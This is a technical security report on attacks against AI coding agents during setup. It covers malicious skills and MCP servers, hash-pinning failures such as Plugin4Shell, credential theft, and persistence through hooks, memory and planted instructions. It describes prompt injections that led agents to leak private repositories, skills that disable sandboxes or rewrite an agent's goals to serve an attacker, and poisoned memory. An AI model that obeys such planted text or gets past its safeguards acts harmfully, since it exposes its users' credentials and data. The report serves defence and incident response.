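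Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so the evidence for the fix is a retest by Charikov and colleagues, who found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, now brings up the approval prompt. Version 1.3 is still unsafe, because NIST lists every version below 1.3.9 as affected by CurXecute, the flaw that let Cursor's own agent add an MCP server.

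As Check Point describes it, the fix compares entries in the settings file, not the programs they start. If an entry names a package without a version, the package can change while the entry stays the same, and the developer would see no prompt.

### A reviewed file that pointed to an unreviewed page

Hashing every approved file can also fail to detect a change. In June 2026, the security firm AIR published an experiment with a skill whose files stayed the same while the instructions it relied on changed.

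The skill offered to build a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, a design tool from Google. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a GitHub skill collection with about 36,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a common sign of quality. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

The skill's instructions for installing Stitch's software directed the agent to a web page on a domain that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the skills.sh marketplace, classified the skill as safe. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way, some of them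 on company accounts.

A hash check would have passed throughout, because users had exactly the files that the reviewers and scanners had examined. The scanners had not assessed what the page might later contain, and no examination on the day of submission could have done so.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the story against the evidence on GitHub, including the submission, the review and the skill itself, which was still available three months later. He points out that the skill's instructions would have been sensible for any new and fast-changing tool, except that the address was wrong. A reviewer could have caught the problem by checking whether Google owned the domain, but had few other clues.

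The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR alone, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace of vetted skills. The Hacker News is skeptical of the figure but considers the method well established. Three weeks earlier, another security firm, Trail of Bits, got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

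A page linked from a skill can become malicious even when the skill's author intends no harm. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a finding by the security firm Manifold Security that some placeholder domains, the stand-in addresses that authors write in examples, were real and redirected visitors to scam sites. These domains appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. The counts don't measure how many agents visited the domains.

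An author can avoid the problem by including the documentation in the skill, so that the hash covers it, though the copy will go out of date. If a skill needs a live page, the harness can treat any installation instruction on the page as a new setup decision and ask the user about it.

### Repositories that change hands

Some approvals are tied to an address, and the address can pass to somebody else. AIR calls this SkillJacking. *Plugin4Shell*, a later AIR report that recounts the company's earlier work, reports 925 affected skills and 134,000 agents using them. It describes the skills as hijacked, but the figures are better read as the number of skills and agents exposed than as the number infected.

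One cause is the weakness Li and Gao found in MCP server registries, where a stranger can claim a GitHub account name that a listing still points to. According to CraftedSignal (2026), the old name becomes available when its owner renames the account.

CraftedSignal also summarizes a study that found 121 skills depending on seven repositories open to takeover. The most popular of these skills had more than 2,000 downloads. Each repository supported an average of 17 skills, so a single abandoned name can expose many users. This study and Li and Gao's work confirm the weakness independently of AIR, but not AIR's much larger numbers.

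No single update can fix the problem in every marketplace, because each one decides how to store its links. GitHub gives every account a number that stays the same when the name changes, so a marketplace could record that number and remove a listing if a different account takes over the address. Pinning a hash would also help, because the agent would accept only the reviewed commit, no matter who controls the repository.

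### Pins that four agents did not check

On September 17, 2026, AIR reported that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce such pins properly. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

The agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked which commit they got. Git can look up a version by its hash or by a name the repository's owner chose, and the owner could exploit this ambiguity to make the agent install other code. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the agent would then report a clean installation at the pinned commit. The hash function was sound, but the agents never computed H(s) to compare with the H(s₀) they had from the marketplace.

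The fix is to identify the commit that is actually on the disk after the download and stop if it differs from the pin. Constantin describes this as a one-line change. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on September 27:

| Agent | Fixed version | Public evidence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16, 2026 | None in the release notes; AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix |
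| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a change that verifies plugin downloads |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No matching changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | AIR says Google confirmed that it is retiring the program |

In June, Google moved Gemini CLI's consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI. GitHub still told Copilot users in its documentation that a pinned plugin was safe from later changes to the repository's branches. AIR says this guarantee failed.

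Digital Matters found no CVE number or vendor advisory. OpenAI's changelog is therefore the best evidence from outside AIR, since OpenAI would have had little reason to add the check if Codex already made it. The version number for Claude Code comes from AIR alone.

The attacker has to control the plugin's repository. According to Digital Matters, this can happen through a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account or a change in the repository's ownership. The attack can work even if the marketplace is run honestly. AIR calls it "zero-click" because people who already have the plugin don't have to do anything for it to work.

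AIR's report suggests that the flaw left fewer agents vulnerable than the millions AIR claims. According to the report, a marketplace could block the main variant by accepting only hosts that reject the misleading names, which in practice means only GitHub. If so, plugins on GitHub, which hosts a large share of agent add-ons, were not exposed to that variant. The restriction would not have protected Gemini CLI, where the ambiguity took a different form.

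AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept, given MCPoison and the registry weaknesses that Li and Gao described a year earlier. AIR also uses its report to advertise its own marketplace, whose customers it says were unaffected. Its argument that the flaw needs a fix in the agent is more convincing, because the agent installs the software and only the agent can check the result.

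### Copied skills that turned malicious later

The simplest way to change software after it has been approved is to publish it and then update it. In August 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, reported a campaign of this kind on skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs.

According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies did nothing harmful at first. Once the copies had a good number of downloads, the attackers added instructions that made agents gather login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them elsewhere.

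One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations. That total counts installations rather than people, and Zenity could not say how many people lost data. Some installations happened while the skills were still harmless, so a copy that nobody updated may never have contained the malicious instructions. Even so, Zenity advises users to delete the skills themselves.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Vercel and GitHub took down the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure. Their quick response suggests the evidence was clear, but it doesn't confirm Zenity's figures.

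The report also weakens the case for relying on popularity, because an attacker can wait for a skill to become popular before changing it.

A hash check at each update would have stopped the changed skills from silently replacing the harmless versions. It would not have protected people who first installed a skill after the change, because they had no earlier approved version to compare it with. They depended on the marketplace to review the new version.

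The five cases differ mainly in what the approval was tied to:

| Case | What the approval was tied to | What changed | Was the user asked again? | What would have caught it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MCPoison | The server's name | The program that Cursor started | No, until version 1.3 | Comparing the whole entry with the approved one |
| AIR's skill | The reviewed files | A web page outside those files | Not about the page | Including the page in the skill, or a new approval before the agent installs anything from it |
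| SkillJacking | The repository's address | Who controlled the address | No, the address looked the same | A verified hash, or a check of the account's permanent number |
| Plugin4Shell | The hash of a reviewed commit | The code the agent received | No, the installation looked correct | Comparing the installed commit with the pin |
| Zenity's campaign | The skill's name and listing | The skill's instructions | No prompt reported | A hash check at each update, and a new review for new users |

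### The cost of asking again

Cursor's fix for MCPoison is strict, so users see more approval prompts. If one developer tidies the spacing in a shared settings file, each of ten colleagues may have to approve every affected server again. These unnecessary prompts add to prompt fatigue, and a colleague who has stopped reading them may approve an attack.

A harness could ask less often by comparing only the parts of an entry that affect what runs, such as the program and its arguments, but its developers would have to identify those parts correctly. Cursor misjudged this in MCPoison by treating the name as the only part that mattered. Asking too often is safer than asking too rarely, at least until a product has a well-tested way to ignore trivial edits.

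The harness can also make the repeated question easier to answer than the first one. The user has to judge a whole project at the first prompt, but after a change the harness can show the old program beside the new one and ask only about the difference. A developer who sees that an entry called "linter" now starts a different program has a specific reason to stop. In a company, one person who has time to review the new version can approve it for everybody, which also reduces the number of prompts.

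### Pinned software that misses security updates

Pinning a software version blocks security fixes as well as harmful changes. *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses an analysis in which the security firm Backslash counted twelve security fixes in Codex CLI in seven weeks. The most serious fix, in version 0.136.0, closed a hole that let a copied repository run its own code without an approval prompt when the user asked Codex to display changes. A team that then pinned Codex at 0.136.0 would have lacked the check against Plugin4Shell, which was added in 0.146.0, and its plugin pins would have been unreliable as a result.

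Release notes are not a dependable way to decide when to update. Neither Cursor's notes for version 1.3 nor Anthropic's for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentioned the security fix in that release. Vendors have a reason to leave such fixes out, since a clear note would show attackers what to look for in older versions. But a team that updates only when the notes list a security problem would have skipped both releases. Claude Code users who updated promptly had the fix three months before AIR published the flaw.

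The best policy therefore depends on the type of software. A harness comes from one known company, receives frequent security fixes and enforces everyone's permissions, so it should stay current, perhaps with a delay of a day or so to avoid unauthorized releases like Cline 2.3.0. Skills come from thousands of authors, many of them unknown, and a skill that consists only of text rarely needs an urgent fix, so pinning it has little downside. MCP servers fall between the two. They are programs with their own flaws, so somebody has to watch for fixes and update the pinned version.

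Approving a publisher's signing key instead of a particular hash lets the harness accept any new version the publisher has signed, so security fixes arrive without a prompt. But the approval also covers whatever else the publisher signs later. In Zenity's campaign, the publishers were the attackers, and they could have signed the malicious update as easily as the harmless original.

### Services that cannot be pinned

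A user cannot hash the code of a remote MCP server, because it stays on the operator's machine. The harness has access only to the server's address, the list of tools it offers and the responses it returns.

The tool list is still worth pinning. A harness can store a hash of the tools' names, descriptions and inputs at the time of approval and ask for approval again if any of them changes. That would catch a server that adds a tool for deleting tickets or adds new instructions for the agent to a description, but not an operator who starts copying every ticket to a third party without changing the list.

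Because the user can't fix the version of these services, the other parts of the approval matter more. The user can limit what the server can do by giving it a token that only reads one project, and can limit how long it has access by letting the approval expire. For example, after 90 days the harness could prompt the developer to confirm that they still use the server, and disconnect it if nobody answers. Expiry doesn't detect a malicious change, and a dishonest operator can do a lot in 90 days. But it does remove servers that their users have forgotten, whose operators may since have sold the business or lost control of the domain.

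## Credentials given to an agent during setup

Disconnecting a forgotten MCP server doesn't necessarily cancel its access. The harness stores the approval, but the service behind the server, such as an issue tracker, controls whether a credential still works. Most credentials that agents use are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who copies one can usually use it from another computer without the agent or the harness.

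### Three ways to get a credential

The simplest way to give an agent access to a service is to supply an API key, a long string that the service issues to a program or account. The developer usually pastes the key into the settings for an MCP server, and the harness passes it to the server at startup. Some people type the key into the chat instead, which puts it in the conversation history and possibly in log files. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that in April 2025, every account on a Mac could read Claude Desktop's settings file, and that Cursor and Windsurf saved conversation logs that any account could read. Those products may have changed since.

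An agent can also use credentials that nobody gave it. Ganesan notes in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) that agents inherit whatever is in the developer's environment, such as SSH keys, cloud logins and tokens for publishing packages. These environments may hold many credentials. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian analyzed data that a worm had stolen from 6,943 machines, more than half of them automated build machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one file would rarely have removed it.

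The third way is delegated access through OAuth, in which the user signs in on the service's own page and the service issues the program an access token. The token permits only certain actions, called its scopes, and usually expires. The service may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that the program uses to get new access tokens without another sign-in.

| | API key supplied by the user | Secret already in the environment | OAuth token |
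| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Location | A settings file, and sometimes chat history or logs | Environment variables, key files and other programs' settings | The harness's own store, such as the Keychain on a Mac or a file on Linux |
| Who can read it | Programs under the user's account, and anyone with the repository if the file is in it | The harness and most programs it starts | Programs that can open the store, and the server that receives the token |
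| Lifetime | Often until someone revokes it | Varies, often unlimited | Often short for the access token, longer for the refresh token |
| Revocation | Cancel it at the service, then replace it wherever it was in use | The same, after working out which secrets the agent could reach | Disconnect the agent at the service; the user's password stays the same |

### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on July 28, makes authorization optional. If a remote server does use it, the server and the harness should follow the specification's version of OAuth, which works like this:

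1. The harness contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and tells the harness where the user can sign in.
2. The harness opens that page in a browser, and the user signs in and approves the requested scopes.
3. The sign-in service returns a one-time code. The harness exchanges it for an access token and proves that it started the sign-in, so the code alone is useless to a thief.
4. The harness sends the token with every request. The server must check that the token was issued for that server.

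The harness should request only the scopes it needs. If a later task needs more, the server can request them, and the user repeats the approval. The harness then requests the old and new scopes together so that earlier tasks keep working. This makes it practical to grant few permissions at first, but the token's permissions tend to grow, and the procedure doesn't remove those the agent has stopped using.

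Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum lifetime. It also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it there. For example, if a ticket server forwards the user's tracker token to the tracker, the tracker's logs may show the wrong program making the request, and limits that depend on knowing the caller may fail. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use it at the others. The ticket server should accept only tokens issued for it and get a separate token from the tracker.

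### Why local servers still get permanent keys

The OAuth procedure doesn't apply to a local server that the harness starts and communicates with directly. Under the specification, such a server should take its credentials from the environment. The credential could be a short-lived token, but someone would have to keep renewing it, so a permanent key is easier.

A local server also needs a way to sign in to the service behind it. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out that MCP doesn't specify how. According to Trail of Bits, some services don't support OAuth, so the developer has to use an API key. GitGuardian also criticizes popular servers' setup guides that show keys and database passwords written directly into the configuration file. A developer who follows such a guide and commits the file exposes the key to everyone who can read the repository.

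*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) and *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how MCP servers use credentials. GitGuardian measured how many credentials leak.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 | Automated secret detection, then a check of whether credentials worked | 24,008 different secrets, 2,117 confirmed valid |
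| Skverer | 5,205 open-source repositories, 2025 | A language model read each README | 53% used static keys or tokens, 8.5% OAuth; 26.4% needed credentials of an unclear type |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers, 2026 | Internet-wide search, then a test connection to each server | 29% used static keys or tokens, 30.45% OAuth, 40.55% no authentication |

GitGuardian sells secret detection, and Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management for agents. GitGuardian's count is large for a new type of file, but it is less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million secrets the company found in public commits that year. The 2,117 is a minimum because some kinds of secret can't be tested automatically.

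Skverer's percentages are rougher because they depend on a language model's reading of documentation. About 30 percent of the repositories also turned out not to contain a real server, so the sample was probably closer to 3,700 servers. Zhou and colleagues tested running servers, and a manual check of 100 found only one mistake. The two studies don't show that OAuth use rose between 2025 and 2026, because Skverer's covers published code, much of it for local use, while Zhou's covers servers on the internet.

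Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. All 119 OAuth servers that they could fully test had at least one flaw, although these were a small and unrepresentative part of the 2,428 OAuth servers they found. The most common flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with a sign-in service. The July specification discourages this method, and Model Context Protocol (2026) plans to remove it in a future version.

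Storing keys more securely solves only part of the problem. Trail of Bits recommends the operating system's encrypted store, and Astrix released a tool that fetches keys from a vault when a server starts. Skverer acknowledges that a key from a vault can be just as broad and long-lived as before. Software can also leak a well-stored key while using it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills and found credential leaks in 520. Usually, a debugging message printed the secret, and the harness passed it to the model with the rest of the output.

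### An API key sent before the user answered

In October 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported a third flaw in Claude Code, now known as CVE-2026-21852. A project's settings could change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests. Claude Code applied the setting and began sending requests while the trust prompt was still on the screen. Each request contained the user's full Anthropic API key, so a malicious project could collect the key even if the user then refused to trust the project.

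Someone who stole an API key could run up charges on the account, but the greater danger came from workspaces, which let a team's API keys share stored files. Because files belong to the workspace rather than to the key that uploaded them, one key could add and delete files, as Donenfeld and Vanunu confirmed. Anthropic blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers found a way around the block, so one developer's mistake could also let a thief read the files of colleagues who had never opened the project.

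Anthropic fixed the flaw on December 28, 2025, and published it on January 21, 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user to accept the trust prompt before it sends any requests, which protects people who refuse a malicious project. It may not protect people who accept one, because the fix, as Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, still lets a project choose where requests are sent.

### The LiteLLM compromise

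LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold several providers' keys. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, these versions stole cloud credentials, SSH keys and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Willison (2026), in *24th March 2026*, also lists command histories and cryptocurrency wallets as targets. The user didn't have to give LiteLLM any of these, because the malicious code could read them from the disk.

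LiteLLM's maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner in their automated build process, according to their statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier, which Willison thinks probably gave them the credentials to publish LiteLLM on PyPI. If so, they used one set of stolen credentials to distribute software that stole many more.

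FutureSearch, whose researchers reported the attack, had received LiteLLM indirectly through an MCP plugin in Cursor. Installing an agent add-on can therefore expose a developer's keys through a package the developer never chose. Trend Micro says people noticed the attack only because a bug in the malware crashed their machines.

heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that the packages were available for a little over five hours and that LiteLLM normally has about 3.4 million downloads a day. That rate implies roughly 750,000 downloads, but the number of victims is unknown, because automated systems download packages repeatedly and many projects ask for an older version. The maintainers say that their official Docker image, a ready-made installation, was safe because it pinned its dependencies. PyPI's administrators removed the malicious packages and the maintainers paused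 new releases, but neither step could cancel the credentials already stolen.

### One theft with two kinds of credential

Suppose an agent needs to read bug reports in one of a team's 40 code repositories. The developer could give it a permanent key that can read and change all 40, or an OAuth token that can only read bug reports in that repository and expires after an hour. Malware copies the credential, and the team discovers the theft 30 days later. The thief can use it for

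exposure time = min(expiry time, revocation time) − theft time

| | Broad permanent key | Narrow one-hour token |
| :- | :- | :- |
| What the thief can read | Code and bug reports in 40 repositories | Bug reports in one repository |
| What the thief can change | All 40 repositories, including their build scripts | Nothing |
| Exposure time | 30 days | At most one hour |
| Exposure time if nobody notices | Unlimited | At most one hour |

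Thirty days may be optimistic. GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

The one-hour limit only helps if the thief didn't also get the refresh token, which the harness may store in the same place. MCP requires sign-in services to replace an ordinary desktop harness's refresh token each time the harness uses it. If the thief and the harness both try to use the same refresh token, the service can detect the reuse and cancel access. But malware that stays on the machine can copy each new access token as it arrives.

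A short token lifetime also does little against prompt injection, because the agent misuses its own valid token. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which a malicious bug report in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones. A one-hour token would have lasted long enough for that attack, but a token limited to the public repository would have stopped it. If a service offers narrow scopes but only long-lived tokens, the narrow scopes are still worth using.

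### Agents with identities of their own

A service usually can't tell an agent from its user when both use the user's credential. If the agent had its own identity, linked to a responsible person, logs could show which of them acted, and an administrator could cut off the agent without locking out the person.

Several organizations are working on agent identity and access. Ganesan's survey includes Microsoft's Entra, a company directory that can register agents with human sponsors, and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force that would treat agents like other automated programs. Another draft, AAuth, would give each agent its own signing key. NIST has started a project on agent identity. The latest MCP release has an extension that lets a company's sign-in system control which services an agent can reach, though Ganesan notes that the underlying method still depends on the user's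 login. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough change to MCP, in which users, agents and servers have verified identities and both sides check every connection.

Ganesan's own proposal adapts passkeys, which let people sign in with a private key held on their device instead of a password. A separate program would keep a different key for each service in secure hardware, where neither the model nor malware could copy it. A person would sign a mandate listing which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, and when the permission ends. For risky actions, the program would also send an approval request to the person's phone.

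The harness, not the model, would report to this program which service the agent had actually connected to, so hostile text couldn't make the agent sign in to an attacker's site. This check would probably also have protected the key in CVE-2026-21852, because the agent would have had no key for the attacker's address.

Nobody has built the full design, so its protection is untested. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop systems can't prove which program requested a signature, so malware might use a key even though it can't copy it. People may also approve requests without reading them, and each service would have to accept the new credentials or rely on an intermediary. An identity doesn't limit access by itself, since a developer in a hurry could sign a mandate for all 40 repositories as easily as create a key for them.

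## How a compromise made at setup persists

A compromise persists if it survives restarts, updates or removal of the software that introduced it. In an agent, it can survive in settings that start a program at each launch, in instructions the agent loads every session, in its stored memory, or in credentials an attacker has already copied elsewhere. A company that replaces a stolen key may lose the new one too if the malware that stole the first is still running.

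| Where it remains | After a restart | After an update of the harness | After uninstalling the add-on responsible | What ends it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Startup settings | The program starts again | The settings usually stay | Changes to other settings files usually stay | Removing the entry from every file that contains it |
| Standing instructions | The agent loads them again | They usually stay | Text added to other files stays | Restoring the files from a clean copy |
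| Stored memory | The agent can use it again | It usually stays | It usually stays | Deleting the memory or checking every entry |
| Copied credentials | They still work | They still work | They still work | Canceling them at the service, or expiry |

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a classification of threats from skills, also states that a skill's effects usually remain after it is uninstalled. An update can help if the new version ignores a dangerous setting, as when Claude Code began ignoring project settings that skip permission prompts. Removing the whole harness stops it from reading its settings, but the settings may still be there when someone reinstalls it.

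### Programs that start again

Harnesses commonly restart an MCP server without asking because the user has already approved it. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a classification of attacks on MCP systems, calls this "configure once, run always". It describes a malicious server that adds its own launch command to the harness's configuration and so runs in the background each time the computer starts. The paper takes this threat from *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and cites no real incident. In Claude Code, an approved server stops when the computer reboots and starts again when the developer next opens the harness.

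The harness is the natural place to prevent this because it decides what to start. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared the designs of 13 defense tools, without testing them, and judged that none covered more than 38 percent of the attacks that the harness should stop first.

A few real skills are also known to have used the agent's startup process. Among their 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, Guo and colleagues found 12 that targeted the agent itself rather than the computer. One of them added a session-start hook to Claude Code's settings. Every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Most of the other skills delivered ordinary malware, which may have persisted in the operating system. The study assigns each skill one main behavior, so it doesn't measure how often that happened.

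Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself), compromised about 323 npm packages in May 2026. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it added a session-start hook to Claude Code's settings and a task to VS Code that ran when someone opened the folder. Both ran the worm's credential stealer again. The worm also searched the computer for other repositories and made the same changes there, using ordinary code without any help from a model.

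Deleting the npm package would not have undone those changes. Claude Code would probably have run the new hook without prompting the developer in a repository they had already trusted, because its saved trust decision covers later versions.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that used configuration files for seven tools: Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. A developer who cleaned only Claude Code's settings would have left six other ways for the malware to start. SafeDep sells protection against malicious packages, but its account of Miasma's method closely matches the one given for Mini Shai-Hulud.

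### Instructions and memory

A hook runs regardless of what the model decides, but a planted instruction works only if the model follows it. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) calls this weaker form of persistence "soft persistence". The attacker plants text in a skill or in stored memory, the harness supplies it to the model in a later session, and the attacker regains control if the model follows the text.

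Soft persistence is less reliable for the attacker, but it can be harder to find. A hook that downloads a program looks suspicious to anyone who reads it, while a harmful sentence in a page of project guidance may not. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that an agent has no way to tell an entry its user wrote from one a skill inserted.

Two of the 12 skills that Guo and colleagues describe rewrote the agent's stated identity and goals. A helper script changed the agent's prompt to make its purpose include serving the attacker, collecting other agents' prompts and spreading to those agents. The researchers classified these skills by reading them, so the cases show what the attackers intended but not how often a model would comply.

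An agent's memory is the notes it keeps about its user and its earlier work. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious npm package changed Claude Code's memory files and one of its hooks. The compromise lasted across all projects, sessions and reboots. The paper also cites a Snyk report of real ClawHub skills that altered agents' memory and identity files.

Agents often shorten or summarize their memory to fit the model's input limit, and they may retrieve only the entries that seem relevant. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested whether these methods remove malicious instructions and found that none did so reliably. A compromised agent could still seem useful on normal tasks, so its owner might have no reason to check.

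Personal agents can also act on stored instructions while the owner is away. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes agents that wake every 30 minutes by default, read a task list they wrote themselves, and carry out the tasks on it. If an attacker adds a task to that list, the agent can carry it out without the owner starting another session.

Few tools address hostile memory entries. Rostamzadeh and colleagues credit at most one of their 13 with covering them.

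### Planted skills and disabled safeguards

A malicious skill can install a second skill that remains after the user deletes the first. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 82 skills that hid an attack behind a useful function. Two of them installed more hidden skills for persistence, and four disabled a sandbox or other safety controls. These counts are probably low, because they assigned each skill one primary goal. A skill that stole credentials and also installed a second skill could count only as theft.

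Liu and colleagues found three skills that used Claude Code's option to skip permission prompts. One of them also sent all the agent's model requests through the attacker's server. A different skill used hooks to monitor every tool call and copy out the agent's memory when a session ended.

A safeguard stays disabled only if the attacker saves the change as a setting or uses a script or hook to repeat it in each session.

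### Credentials that have left the computer

A stolen credential outlasts the malware that took it, and credentials can also leak without an attacker. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro, a firm that sells agent security, found secrets in some of the approvals that Claude Code saves when a developer picks "don't ask again". Some of the settings files holding those approvals ended up in public repositories.

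Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files and another 1,160 in repository histories, shared settings and saved agent transcripts. Deleting the settings file doesn't help much, because Git keeps earlier versions and other people may have copied the repository. The owner has to revoke the secret itself.

### When a temporary manipulation becomes lasting

A hostile web page can make an agent write a misleading summary. The summary may do harm, but the manipulation ends with the session because the next one starts without the page. The manipulation persists if the agent writes something that a later session will read or run, such as a memory entry or a hook. In CurXecute, for example, a message led Cursor's agent to add an MCP server.

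How easily a compromise persists depends on the agent's design. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five agents, including OpenHands, that keep no memory between tasks. Cline and Gemini CLI give the model a tool for saving instructions that later sessions load. Some agents without memory still load instruction files that their users wrote. If such an agent can edit any file in the project, a prompt injection may be able to change those instructions.

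A harness could request the user's approval before the agent saves anything for later sessions, though this would mean more prompts. *Zombie Agents* recommends recording where each memory entry came from and checking tool calls that memory has influenced. This record would also make recovery easier, since the owner could delete everything that came from one web page or skill, but it would help less if the malicious code could edit it.

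### Removed from the marketplace but still installed

An installed skill is a folder on the user's disk, so the agent keeps loading it after a marketplace removes the listing. If the marketplace is only an index, the original repository may also stay online.

In February 2026, ClawHub removed a malicious skill the day after Snyk discovered it. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a variant was still active and had nearly 100 installations. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says ClawHub has since removed the skills from these early campaigns or marked them as malicious. Marking a skill helps users who look it up again, but few people do that for software they already have.

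Some software stores can act on installed copies. Microsoft keeps a block list of malicious VS Code extensions, and VS Code automatically uninstalls any extension on it. The known responses to malicious skills at ClawHub, skillsmp, skills.rest and skills.sh have been to remove, delist or mark them, which doesn't show that these marketplaces can disable a copy on someone's computer. After the takedown on skills.sh, Zenity still told users to delete the skills themselves. The operator of a remote MCP server can switch it off for everyone, but a registry that only lists the server cannot.

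Marketplaces for skills should probably offer remote removal of malicious skills, which would protect people who never read security news. Removal would not delete any hooks or memory entries the skill had added, or undo the theft of credentials. It would also give whoever controls the marketplace the power to remove software, including security tools, from every user's machine.

### Recovering from a compromise

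The order of the steps matters because an active hook can steal a new credential as soon as someone stores it on the computer.

1. **List what is installed.** The list should cover skills, plugins, MCP servers, hooks, instruction files, memory and scheduled tasks, at the user level and in every project. A company can't do this from central records alone. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives companies transcripts of Claude Code sessions, misses local hooks and configuration. Someone has to inspect the machines, preferably without opening the affected projects in an agent or editor that might run their startup commands.

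2. **Remove the settings and instructions.** *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that clearing the conversation history or replacing the model is not enough. It calls for inspecting and rebuilding startup settings, project hooks, editor tasks, skills, plugins and any configuration that synchronizes between computers. Restoring an instruction file from before the compromise is safer than searching it for bad sentences, because a reader may miss one.

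3. **Replace the credentials.** The owner should cancel the old ones immediately, from a clean computer, and keep the new ones off the affected machine until it is safe. In September 2025, after the first Shai-Hulud worm, CISA told organizations to review their npm dependencies and immediately replace all developer credentials. That includes credentials the agent never used.

4. **Rebuild the machine if unknown code has run on it.** Deleting known changes doesn't rule out others. Hall found that the altered Claude Code extension contained code for persisting on macOS, Linux and Windows, outside the agent's own settings, and he advises organizations that used it to bring in incident responders. Rebuilding means reinstalling the operating system and restoring only files that someone has checked.

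5. **Check every machine that shares the project.** Colleagues and automated build systems may have copied the same hooks. If the malicious settings remain in the shared repository, a developer can rebuild a laptop in the morning and download them again in the afternoon.

Rebuilding takes at least several hours and isn't always necessary. If a skill contained only text, and reliable logs show that the agent ran nothing because of it, deleting the skill and checking the agent's memory may be enough. Logs stored on the affected computer are weaker evidence, because malicious code may have changed them.

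This procedure comes from incident reports and general security practice, and there is little research on how well it works for agents. Chen, Wang and colleagues found the literature weak on protecting memory and withdrawing permissions. They list a lack of incident response among the failures that let vulnerabilities persist.

### How long compromises last

People often assume that a compromise made at setup lasts longer than one made during operation. The published figures on duration mostly measure something else:

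| Case | Published figure | What it measures |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Malicious skills studied by Liu and colleagues | About three months | Time before outside researchers found them |
| Altered Claude Code extension | 11 hours | Time the marketplace served it |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About eight hours | Time before a clean release replaced it |
| Leaked credentials tested by GitGuardian | More than 64 percent of those valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026 | How long owners left credentials active |

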